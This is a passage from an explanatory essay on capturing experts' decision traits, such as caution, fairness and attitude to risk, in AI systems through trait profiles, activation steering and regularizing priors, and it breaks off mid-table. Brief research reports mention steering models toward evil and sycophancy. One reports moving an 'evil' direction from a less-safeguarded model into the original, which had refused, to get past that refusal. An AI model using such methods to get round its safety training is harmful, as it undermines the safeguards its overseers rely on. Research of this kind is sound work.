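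Two other qualities, decision-making competence and forecasting skill, seem to last better. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a test of decision-making competence, which scores how well people avoid known errors, such as changing their choice when someone rewords the same options. People with higher scores reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives. In a later 11-year study, young people's scores predicted their scores on such tests at about age 30. In the forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers began in 2011, most of the top forecasters in one year were among the best again the next year.

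These are skills, however, and an engineer can train a system to forecast well using the outcomes of past events, without copying any particular forecaster. Experts are harder to replace as a source for attitude to risk, even though that trait is also harder to measure.

### A formula that beats its expert

An inconsistent expert can still be worth copying if a model reproduces how she usually judges and leaves out her lapses. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to clinicians' judgments of whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formulas generally matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, even though he had derived them only from the clinicians' judgments.

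Suppose an expert's judgments have a correlation of 0.80 with a formula fitted to them and 0.30 with the truth. If the part of the judgments that the formula doesn't capture is all random error, the formula's correlation with the truth is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. The formula does better than the expert because it always gives the same answer for the same facts.

But the part of an expert's judgment that the formula misses may include knowledge. A medic may notice that a patient's skin has turned grey, which no one recorded. Let m be the formula's correlation with the truth, and c the correlation between the truth and the part of her judgment that the formula misses. If her judgments correlate 0.8 with the formula's, their correlation with the truth is 0.8m + 0.6c, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The formula is then more accurate than she is only if c is less than a third of m, so an expert who sees much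 that the data don't record should be more accurate than the formula.

Later work makes the expert's individual contribution look smaller. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas could predict well even if they weighted every fact equally, or used random weights with the right sign. Kahneman and colleagues report that equal-weight rules are often about as accurate as statistical models built with outcome data. They also report that in several hundred contests over 60 years, algorithms beat professionals about half the time and roughly tied with them otherwise. If equal weights do this well, a formula fitted to an expert may succeed mostly because it is consistent, rather than because it captures how she weighs the facts.

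Each of these contests had a correct answer. A formula fitted to a medic's triage choices would also remove her lapses, but no outcome could show whether her usual policy was good. The formula would preserve any bias she applied consistently.

### Belief or attitude to risk?

Like the Alcoa employees' insurance choices, an expert's decisions at work have real consequences. In *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023) use experts' past decisions to infer their beliefs. In their example of parole in New York, they assume that a board refuses parole when it thinks a prisoner is likely to reoffend, so they treat the probability of refusal as an estimate of how likely the board thinks the prisoner is to reoffend.

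Falconer and colleagues fitted a model to 80 percent of 9,580 first parole hearings and tested it on the rest. The model predicted about 80 percent of the decisions correctly. Someone who always guessed "refused" would have been right 73 percent of the time, so the recorded facts explain only some of what the boards did. A prisoner's recorded ethnicity also changed the prediction, so the method can expose a possible bias but can also reproduce it. They point out that ethnicity may stand in for facts missing from the data.

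The weakest step is treating the chance of refusal as the board's belief about the chance of reoffending. For a 29-year-old man convicted of driving under the influence, the method infers a belief of about 99 percent. But suppose the board refuses everyone it thinks has more than a 30 percent chance of reoffending. It would refuse this man almost every time even if it put his chance at 40 percent, and the 99 percent would then only measure how predictable its decision is. Falconer and colleagues leave the accuracy of the inferred beliefs to future research and suggest checking them against known outcomes.

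The problem is general because, as Weber and colleagues argued, someone who seems cautious may just see more risk. For example, two surgeons might each have to choose between an operation that gives a patient 20 more years if it succeeds and none if it fails, and a drug that gives fewer years for certain. Both choose the drug whenever it offers more than 5 years.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
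| Believed chance that the operation succeeds | 50% | 25% |
| Attitude to risk | Cautious (square-root curve) | Indifferent to risk |
| Certain years worth as much as the operation | 5 | 5 |
| The same, if the chance is known to be 50% | 5 | 10 |

With the utility function from earlier, the operation is worth 20 × q^(1/(1−r)) guaranteed years, where q is the believed chance of success. Surgeon A therefore values it at 20 × 0.5² = 5 years, and Surgeon B values it at 20 × 0.25 = 5 years. More cases of this kind would not distinguish the two surgeons, and their records could be identical over a whole career. For example, if the operation offered 40 years instead of 20, both would value it at 10.

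The difference appears only when the facts change. Suppose a trial shows that the operation succeeds half the time, and the drug offers 7 years. Surgeon A still chooses the drug, but Surgeon B now operates. A system fitted to their past choices could not predict which surgeon would switch.

To tell them apart, an engineer needs information beyond the choices. The simplest approach is to ask each surgeon how likely she thinks success is, or to state the chance in the case description. Surgeon B's choices would then show that she is not cautious. This works only if the surgeons report their beliefs accurately and accept the stated chances, and a confident surgeon may not think that an average success rate applies to her. The same problem arises with the pathologists in the melanoma study. One who diagnoses more invasive cancers may see more signs of invasion, or may be more afraid of missing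 one.

### Moral choices that change

Developers also elicit moral preferences, usually by asking people to make a long series of choices and fitting a model to the answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answers when asked again. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, members of the public, not transplant doctors, chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and their features in a different order.

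The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in a second, more complicated one. When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people almost never changed their answer. In the second study's three controversial cases, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent for both studies. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer in any of the six cases.

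These figures measure how often people gave their usual answer, while the fingerprint examiners' figures measure how often they repeated an earlier decision. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give matching answers on two occasions 76 percent of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² is 0.76. The examiners matched their earlier decisions 86 to 90 percent of the time, after a much longer gap. But the tasks had little in common, so this is not a fair comparison of experts and laypeople.

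Many of the changed answers seem to reflect close calls rather than carelessness. In the controversial cases, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar priority according to a model of their other choices. Ignoring reversals on close calls may therefore do little harm to a model of a person's usual policy.

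Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. Simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 89 percent, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule precisely. Comparing the 80 and 73 percent figures is imprecise because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, but a single session evidently captures only part of how one person differs from another.

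In a larger study with similar results, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 members of the public over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time. The researchers trained a model on each person's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The least stable group's errors also tended to increase as more choices separated the test from the training data.

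Some people came to rely more on the one or two features that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they thought. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which it was. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, though this can change the answers. In interviews with 20 people about the same kind of decision, four changed their opinions during the discussion (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*).

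## What does a trait vector specify, and how well does it hold?

A trait vector can be a profile of target scores or a direction in a model's internal activations. An engineer could use both, for example by measuring a medic's caution at 0.7 and then shifting a model's activations along a caution direction until its answers also score 0.7. The model would reliably match the medic in new situations only if the medic still scored 0.7 there and the shift still had the same effect on the model.

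### Scoring decisions in triage

DARPA's battlefield triage programme, In the Moment, works with trait profiles. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build systems to match them, and CACI International tests whether people will delegate decisions to those systems.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe an early version in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using six attributes they chose from earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

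| Attribute | What a high scorer does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even at a cost in time or goodwill | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats patients alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a narrow range of outcomes, even if the average is a little worse | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
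| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if some must go without care | 21 |

Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios, each meant to test one attribute. Each scenario's writer labeled the answers as showing a high or low level of that attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels.

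Hu and colleagues steered a language model with instructions that defined the attribute and described how someone with a high or low level of it behaves. They also used a voting method, in which the model answered each question five times under the target instructions and five times under the opposite ones. Each answer under the target instructions added one vote to the chosen option, and each answer under the opposite instructions subtracted one. Suppose a model picks option A three times and B twice when told to be fair, but A four times and B once when told to be unfair. A's total is 3 − 4, or −1, and B's is 2 − 1, or +1, so B wins. The subtraction cancels the model's tendency to choose A whatever its instructions.

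The best of the four models tested was a version of Llama 2. Without instructions, it picked the high answer 49 percent of the time and the low answer 51 percent. With instructions, it gave the intended answer 80 percent of the time for high targets and 76 percent for low ones, and voting raised these figures to 83 and 86 percent. Taking five votes under the target instructions alone did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from the subtraction. Falcon, the weakest model, fell from 61 to 47 percent on high targets. All four were small models from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better.

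These figures show that a model can recognise which answer the researchers meant to be the fair one, for example. They don't show that it can copy a medic, because the targets had only two levels and did not come from any medic's measured scores.

Later systems accept intermediate targets. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a language model scores every option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, and the system picks the option whose scores are closest to the target. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a similar design for In the Moment, in which a language model judges the options and a regression model chooses between them. Because the judge's scores don't depend on which expert the system is copying, an engineer can reuse them for every expert.

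Suppose the target is 0.8 for fairness and 0.3 for risk aversion. Option A scores 0.9 and 0.7, and option B scores 0.5 and 0.4. The straight-line distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or 0.41, for A and √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32, for B, so the system picks B. But if the squared gap in fairness counted double, A would be closer. An expert who puts fairness first might therefore choose A, but the two target scores don't specify which attribute she puts first.

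Some attributes, such as moral desert and fairness, conflict by definition. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. A model with no target treats the thief first because of the injuries, but with a target of high moral desert it treats the other patient first. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, forbids favouring patients for their past actions. A profile with top scores for both attributes would need another rule for deciding between them.

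### Two medics with the same profile

One of Hu and colleagues' scenarios shows how hard it is to infer someone's attitude to risk from a choice. A medic at a field hospital has six wounded soldiers to treat and only an inexperienced assistant to help. She can treat all six with the assistant, giving each a moderate chance of survival. Or she can treat three herself, giving them a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, giving them a low chance. The researchers labelled the second option risk-averse.

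The scenario gives no numbers, so suppose that "moderate" means a 50 percent chance of survival, "high" means 90 and "low" means 10, and that each soldier's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose also that two medics have the same attitude to risk, described by applying the earlier square-root curve to the number of survivors. The first medic faces this choice. The second has a slightly better assistant, so treating everyone together gives each soldier a 55 percent chance.

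| Option | Average survivors | Standard deviation | Certain survivors worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat three, delegate three | 3.0 | 0.73 | 2.95 |
| Treat six together, 50% chance each | 3.0 | 1.22 | 2.83 |
| Treat six together, 55% chance each | 3.3 | 1.22 | 3.16 |

The first medic counts both options as saving three patients on average, and delegates three patients because that makes the number saved more predictable. The second treats all six together because that saves 3.16 on average, compared with 2.95 for delegating. If researchers scored only the choices, they would record the first medic as highly risk averse and the second as not, although their attitudes to risk are identical. The same could happen with a single written scenario if two medics read "moderate" differently.

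The labels also assume that a medic cares about the total number of survivors. A medic who thinks it reckless to leave any soldier with a 10 percent chance would treat all six together out of caution, but her answer would count as low risk aversion.

The opposite problem arises when two medics earn the same score in different ways. Suppose each answers 12 probes about risk, roughly the number Cohn and colleagues used per attribute in one study. In half of the probes, a helicopter is on its way.

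| Cautious answers | Medic A | Medic B |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter on its way | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No evacuation possible | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Overall score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the helicopter is cancelled, medic A becomes cautious and medic B becomes bold. Neither an average nor a distribution of their answers shows this difference in their if-then signatures. Cohn and colleagues compare a system with a person using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The divergence between these two medics would be zero, because both gave six cautious and six bold answers.

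A system that matched the medics' shared score by choosing the cautious option at random half the time would agree with each medic in half of all cases. Following each medic's own pattern could raise agreement to 83 percent. But learning the pattern takes more data, because splitting 12 probes between two situations leaves only six for each, and real triage involves many more than two situations.

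### Do medics trust a system that matches them?

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four traits in 64 military medical staff: how much each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured members of their own unit, protected themselves from danger, and searched for new patients instead of staying with current ones. The four did not include general risk aversion or protocol focus, which are both in Hu and colleagues' set.

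The researchers then showed participants decisions from three systems: one with a target close to their own scores, one with a target far from them, and a baseline with no target. The targeted systems matched their targets better than the baseline did, both on each of the four attributes and on combined profiles taken from real participants. These profiles go well beyond the high and low targets used in 2024.

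Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 for one attribute and 0.23 for several, so similarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in trust. An earlier study of 32 medics by Cohn and colleagues found no significant link. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, however, they delegated to the matched one 85 percent of the time. Both results can hold because some people rate everything generously and others harshly, which weakens a correlation across people but matters much less when each person compares two systems.

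Civilians react similarly. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 people without medical training. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations helped mostly when the participant already agreed with the AI.

Neither study rules out the possibility that people simply trust whoever agrees with them, because in both, similarity meant making similar decisions. Testing whether shared traits matter would require a system that has the participant's traits but reaches a different decision, for instance because it knows more about the patient. Expectations about AI could also affect trust. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that organisers of a British trial waited until after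 the exercise to tell medics they had been dealing with AI, and that analysis was still under way.

McVay and colleagues also evaluated staff in virtual reality, where the staff moved freely through a more realistic emergency. Their scores from the earlier scenarios predicted aspects of their behavior, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This is the part of the evaluation most relevant to copying an expert, because it is direct evidence that a profile can carry over to a new setting. However, the published slides give no effect sizes, and both settings involved triage.

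DARPA originally planned a second phase on mass-casualty triage. The second phase described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, which began in April 2025, also covers cybersecurity. Kitware reports that people delegated 60 percent of decisions to AI in the first phase and gives 85 percent as the new goal. Success in cybersecurity would show that the procedure works in another field, but showing that a medic's caution carries over would require the same people to take part in both.

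### Finding a direction inside a model

Engineers can use prompts, training or direct changes to a model's internal activity to make the model match a target profile. Changing the internal activity directly requires a trait direction. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues present an automated way to find a direction in these numbers for any trait that someone can describe in words.

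Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the method to the Big Five and set out the steps. A strong language model first reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of opposing instructions, such as "be careless" and "be careful", along with 40 questions that give the trait a chance to show. It also writes a guide for scoring answers from 0 to 100. The model under study then answers half the questions under both kinds of instruction, while the researchers record its activations and average them over each set of answers. The difference between the averages is the direction:

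v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of v to its activations h at one layer while it writes:

new h = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The other half of the questions test whether α has this effect.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the average is (3, 1) for cautious answers and (1, 2) for reckless ones, v is the difference, (2, −1). A push with α = 0.5 adds half of v, which moves activations of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). Researchers can also use v to measure how strongly activations express the trait. They multiply each number in the activations by the matching number in v, add the results and divide by the length of v, which is 2.24. The result is 0.9 before the push and 2.0 after it.

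Anthropic tested the method mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make things up) in two small open models. Pushing a model along each direction produced the matching behaviour, so the directions affect what the models do and are not just correlated with it. The researchers also wrote instructions that encouraged a trait to varying degrees. Readings along the trait's direction, taken before the model began its answer, predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

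The researchers then trained the models on data that made them worse, including wrong answers to maths problems. This training unexpectedly also made the models more evil and sycophantic. Subtracting an unwanted trait's direction after training reversed the change but made the models less capable. Adding the direction during training worked better. The added direction already produced the trait, so training did less to build it into the models. When the researchers stopped adding the direction, the models behaved well, with little or no loss of ability.

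Researchers can also use directions to screen data before training. Anthropic measured how strongly samples from a large set of real conversations activated each direction. Models trained on the samples that most activated the sycophancy direction became the most sycophantic. Anthropic also found samples this way that a language model judge had missed. Requests for romantic role-play, for example, activated the sycophancy direction.

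Researchers can therefore use a direction to detect a shift toward a known fault. Copying an expert is harder because the engineer has to reach a particular level of a trait without changing anything else.

### How much trait does a push add?

Doubling α does not double the trait, and the same α has very different effects on different traits. Feng and colleagues measured how strongly answers expressed each trait on a scale from 0 to 100:

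| Direction | No push | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Nervous | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Dependable | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The model was already so dependable that it could hardly become more so. Feng and colleagues attribute its resistance to self-interest to safety training. The effect also depends on the layer. With α = 1, the carelessness score was 84 at layer 20 but only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25. An engineer who wants a caution score of 0.7 therefore has to find the right α by trial and error for each trait, layer and model.

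A language model assigned the scores, which are reasonably trustworthy because its ratings of 200 answers had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. But most of these tests measure how an answer sounds, while an engineer copying a medic's decision traits cares about choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang built directions for altruism and forgiveness and tested them in standard games from game theory. Steering changed both the models' moves and the reasons they gave, but the two did not always change together.

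Some traits may not be adjustable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from the strongest steering. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. A trait was "intractable" if it started low and barely changed, or if the model refused to produce the examples that the method needs.

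Only 28 of the 53 traits were steerable in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated styles such as hyperbole, and rigid adherence to protocol was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist which of 17 traits are desirable in a clinician. Neither model showed any of the ten undesirable traits by default, including risk aversion and rigidity about protocol. To copy a cautious medic who follows the rules, an engineer would therefore have to steer a model away from its defaults and toward traits the psychologist considered undesirable.

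Zeng and colleagues conclude that directions are more useful for describing a model's tendencies than for adjusting them. Their categories are coarse, and gpt-oss graded all the answers, including its own. But changing the thresholds moved at most 10 of the 53 traits to another category.

### Can an engineer add traits together?

A profile with several scores requires several pushes at once, and adding them works best if the directions are independent. Researchers check this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If two directions have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, a push of one unit along the first also moves the activations 0.6 units along the second.

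Feng and colleagues argue that the directions for the Big Five traits are nearly independent and can be added and subtracted. In their main test, they kept the push toward being outgoing constant and varied the push toward compassion. Each additional unit of the compassion push raised the agreeableness score by 5.3 points and the extraversion score by only 0.6. This supports their claim, but only for one pair of traits.

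Other pairs in the same study overlap a great deal, with cosine similarities of 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.60 between nervous and careless. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned these associations from human writing, in which calm people are often reliable. When they pushed the model only toward nervousness, its nervousness score rose from 13 to 97 and its carelessness score from 3 to 18. This side effect is much smaller than one would expect from the overlap alone. It is still unwelcome in triage, where an engineer who makes a system more nervous so that it watches for danger might also make it more careless.

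A push can also have side effects on behaviour that has no obvious connection to the trait. Without a push, one model gave unsafe answers to 25.3 percent of a standard set of harmful requests. A push toward inventiveness raised this to 29.8 percent, while a push toward nervousness lowered it to 21.1 percent.

Findings differ on how much trait directions overlap in general. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly independent directions for the Big Five. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found strong overlaps, for example between extraversion and openness, and simply adding the directions made the text incoherent before the personality changed much. Its method builds the directions one after another, adjusting each for the earlier ones, which reduced the overlap and kept the text coherent.

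*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that removing the overlap completely, by forcing all the directions to be at right angles, made steering much weaker. Part of what makes a model agreeable also seems to make it open, so removing the shared part removes some of the agreeableness. The final method separates only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covered all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen. For each pair, they applied both pushes at full strength and compared each trait's score with its score when only that trait was pushed.

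| Type of pair | Both traits hold up | One trait wins | Both collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Overall, 37 percent of pairs combined well, but only 29 percent did when both traits were steerable, and those are the traits an engineer has most reason to adjust. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' result because they used weaker pushes, and pairs that collapse at full strength may combine well at half strength. Still, the low rates make success with one pair poor evidence that another will combine well. A profile with six attributes has 15 pairs, and two pushes that work well together may still fail when an engineer adds a third.

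### Does a direction mean the same thing everywhere?

Researchers usually extract a direction while the model is acting as its ordinary helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, also extracted directions under a range of other personas and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction depending on the persona. These differences followed consistent patterns across traits and personas, and were associated with differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well the directions measured the trait.

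A caution direction extracted from a model's default persona may therefore be inaccurate once someone tells the model to act as a combat medic. Engineers could extract it again for that role, but they would have to know in advance which roles the model will take on. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which mapped directions for 240 traits, found that models are only loosely tethered to their default persona. A model may therefore also change role when nobody intended it to, which would make the direction a less reliable measure of caution when engineers most need one.

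Prompts can also override steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, directions in the model's activations worked well for detecting personality, but how well they steered it depended strongly on context. When a prompt explicitly described a personality, the model followed the prompt. An engineer could set a system's level of caution through its activations, then lose the effect when a user asks it to be daring.

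Directions can still carry over between training stages and between versions of a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits, including sycophancy and humour, through successive stages of training and found that their directions stayed informative from one stage to the next. Zeng and colleagues took a direction for evil from a modified version of gpt-oss with weaker safeguards, because the original refused to produce the evil answers needed to find one. Adding it to the original raised the average evil score to as much as 62 out of 100, though results varied widely between answers. In some answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward something harmful, and then avoided it.

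These transfers were between closely related models. Different models organise traits differently, and the layer where steering works best differed between Qwen and gpt-oss. An engineer who replaces a system's underlying model can keep the expert's profile but will probably have to find the directions again.

### Letting the situation set the level

Some developers no longer treat the level of a trait as fixed. Feng and colleagues' system processes the conversation before each reply and sets a steering strength between −2 and +2 for each of the Big Five. In one example, the model plays a food truck owner who is invited to join a trade association while customers are queuing and equipment is failing. The reply is calm and orderly without steering, but with steering the owner sounds frazzled and says he can't commit right now. On a test of general knowledge, the system applied almost no steering,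 and one model's accuracy was 70 percent, compared with 71 percent without the system.

Kitware is adding something similar to triage-style profiles. Its newer algorithms predict how relevant each attribute is to a decision, so the system can weigh them against one another. This could settle the earlier conflict between fairness and moral desert in a particular case, which a list of scores cannot do.

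Both designs take the situation into account, but how they use it depends on where the rule comes from. Feng and colleagues' system relies on the model to predict how a described character would react. For the two medics with the helicopter, a model might correctly treat losing the evacuation as important, but it could not predict from their identical scores that one becomes cautious and the other bold. To reproduce that difference, it would need examples of each medic's decisions with and without a helicopter.

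## What does a regularizing prior do with an uncertain trait?

An engineer who doubts a measured trait may not want a system to match it exactly. A regularizing prior specifies character more loosely, because the system can depart from its default when there is enough to gain. It changes the goal the system learns to pursue, unlike steering along a trait direction.

The idea has a simple form in reinforcement learning, in which a program, known as an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, introduced a method that they later named affinity-based reinforcement learning. The agent maximises

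expected reward − λ × L

L measures the distance from the default. It is the average, across all possible actions, of the squared difference between an action's frequency in the agent's choices and its frequency under the prior. The developer chooses how heavily to penalize that distance by setting λ (lambda).

In the first test, an agent had to reach a destination on a small grid. The prior gave turning left a probability of 0, going straight 0.6 and turning right 0.4, on the premise that right turns are safer in traffic. With λ at 2, the trained agent never turned left, and it reached destinations on its left by making a series of right turns.

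Other methods also penalise distance from a prior, but mostly to help the agent learn. One popular method uses a prior that favours all actions equally, which keeps the agent exploring. Maree and Omlin's prior instead describes a character and is the same in every situation, so a non-expert can read it and know roughly how the agent will behave.

### A choice between two options

Suppose a triage system has to choose between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky treatment earns 0.4 more reward on average. The medic whom the system should resemble chooses it in 30 percent of such cases, so the engineer sets its prior probability at 0.3. Let p be the probability that the trained system chooses it. With two options, both squared differences equal (p − 0.3)², so L does too, and the system maximises

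0.4p − λ(p − 0.3)²

Raising p earns reward at a constant rate of 0.4, while the penalty rises faster the further p moves above 0.3. The two balance when 0.4 = 2λ(p − 0.3), which gives

p = 0.3 + 0.4/(2λ)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. The last column shows the result for a medic who takes the risk half the time.

| λ | Risky choices with a prior of 0.3 | Risky choices with a prior of 0.5 |
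|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

If the engineer measures a medic at 0.3 and her true rate is 0.5, the system will take the risk 20 percentage points less often than it would with the right prior. Changing λ from 20 to 0.5 does not shrink that error. The error disappears only when λ is so low that the system always takes the risk and so keeps none of the medic's caution.

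A high λ protects against errors in the reward. Suppose the two treatments are equally good and the reward overrates the risky one by 0.4. The system then chooses the risky one 10 percentage points too often when λ is 2, and 40 percentage points too often when λ is 0.5. A high λ therefore makes sense for an engineer who trusts the measured trait more than the reward.

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If the engineer counted rewards in units a tenth as large, the advantage of the risky treatment would be 4 instead of 0.4. With λ still at 2, the system would choose the risky treatment every time.

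### Five personalities and five assets

*Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?* (Maree and Omlin, 2022) used the method to build investment advisers with different personalities. Each agent started with a property worth 2 million Norwegian kroner and a mortgage of the same size. It invested 10,000 kroner a month for 334 months, or 3.34 million in all, which it divided among savings, property, stocks, extra mortgage payments and luxury goods. Returns followed historical indices for American stocks, Norwegian property and Norwegian interest rates, and luxury goods lost 20 percent of their value a year.

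There was one agent for each of the Big Five traits. All the agents had the same reward, the change in their portfolio's value, but each had its own prior. Domain experts helped to score, from −1 to 1, how much a person high in each trait would favour each asset. Maree and Omlin replaced negative scores with zeros, scaled the rest to add up to one, and set λ to 2.

| Agent | Prior | Final portfolio (million kroner) |
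|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 100% stocks | 27.7 |
| Openness | 84% stocks, 16% luxury goods | 22.4 |
| Agreeableness | 44% savings, 36% stocks, 20% mortgage | 20.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 65% mortgage, 28% property, 7% savings | 18.8 |
| Neuroticism | 64% savings, 24% mortgage, 12% stocks | 16.4 |

(The paper prints the mortgage share for agreeableness as 0.02, but the expert scores imply 0.20, and only that figure makes the shares add up to one.)

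The priors changed what the agents did. Luxury goods lose money, so an agent that maximized only reward would never buy them, but the openness agent did. Stocks grew faster than the other assets for almost the whole period, and buying nothing else would have earned the most. The extraversion agent bought only stocks because its prior happened to match the most profitable strategy. The neuroticism agent ended up with 11.3 million kroner less.

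The extraversion prior favors only stocks, which is an odd result of the arithmetic. *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Maree, 2023) describes how experts rated the importance of five properties, such as low risk and novelty, to each personality type, and how well each asset did on each property. Multiplying the matching ratings and adding up the products gives extraversion a total of 6.0 for stocks, 2.8 for luxury goods, 2.5 for savings, 2.3 for property and 1.3 for mortgage payments. These totals are all positive, but the published scores for each personality add up to about zero, so the scaling must have subtracted that personality's average. This pushed every asset except stocks below zero, and the next step turned the negative scores into zeros.

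If the prior had followed the original totals, about 40 percent of the money would have gone into stocks instead of all of it. Maree notes that no agent invested in an asset with a zero in its prior. The experts had rated stocks only as the best match for extraverts, but the zeros in effect ruled out every other asset.

A more basic problem is that nobody tested whether people with these personalities want these investments. Earlier research found that people are happier when their spending suits their personality, and Maree and Omlin assumed that the same is true of investing. That is a big assumption, because the Alcoa employees' insurance choices predicted almost nothing about how they invested their pensions. Maree also assumes that the links between personality and assets stay the same over time. If those links are wrong for a particular customer, she could give up millions of kroner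 to satisfy a preference she doesn't have.

A follow-up with real bank customers did not test the link either. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management*, estimated four customers' personalities from their spending records and trained an agent for each to combine the five advisers. With λ at 5, the portfolios reached between 20.9 and 23.8 million kroner. The agents also did at least as well on a "satisfaction index" as a weighted average of the advisers, and one customer's agent scored 19.5, compared with 14.5 for the average. But Maree and Omlin calculated the index from the same expert scores and trained the agents to maximise it. The index therefore measures how well a portfolio fits the assumed preferences, which may not be the customer's own.

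### When the prior ignores the situation

The agents changed their behaviour over the years, although the investment priors stayed the same. The conscientiousness agent bought property at first and later paid down its mortgage. The agreeableness and neuroticism agents moved into savings towards the end. Maree and Omlin interpreted this as a sign that the agents had learned to avoid risk with age, as financial advisers recommend. Neither the reward nor the priors explicitly included risk.

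A simpler explanation is that an agent required to put most of its money into savings overall loses least by buying stocks early, when they have decades to grow, and saving late. It would then look like a cautious older investor without having any attitude to risk. In their follow-up, Maree and Omlin left open whether the agents were simply maximising profit while keeping to the required mix. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models*, later found that the agents' choices depended mostly on the age of the portfolio and less on market signals, which fits this explanation.

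It works only if the penalty applies to the agent's overall mix of actions and not to each decision separately. The algorithm in Maree and Omlin's first paper appears to average the agent's actions over a batch of 256 time steps before comparing them with the prior.

This detail can matter a lot. Suppose the risky treatment scores 0.4 higher than the safe one when a helicopter is on its way and 0.4 lower when evacuation is impossible. Both situations are equally common, the prior is 0.3, and λ is 2.

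| Risky choices | Helicopter on its way | No evacuation possible | Overall |
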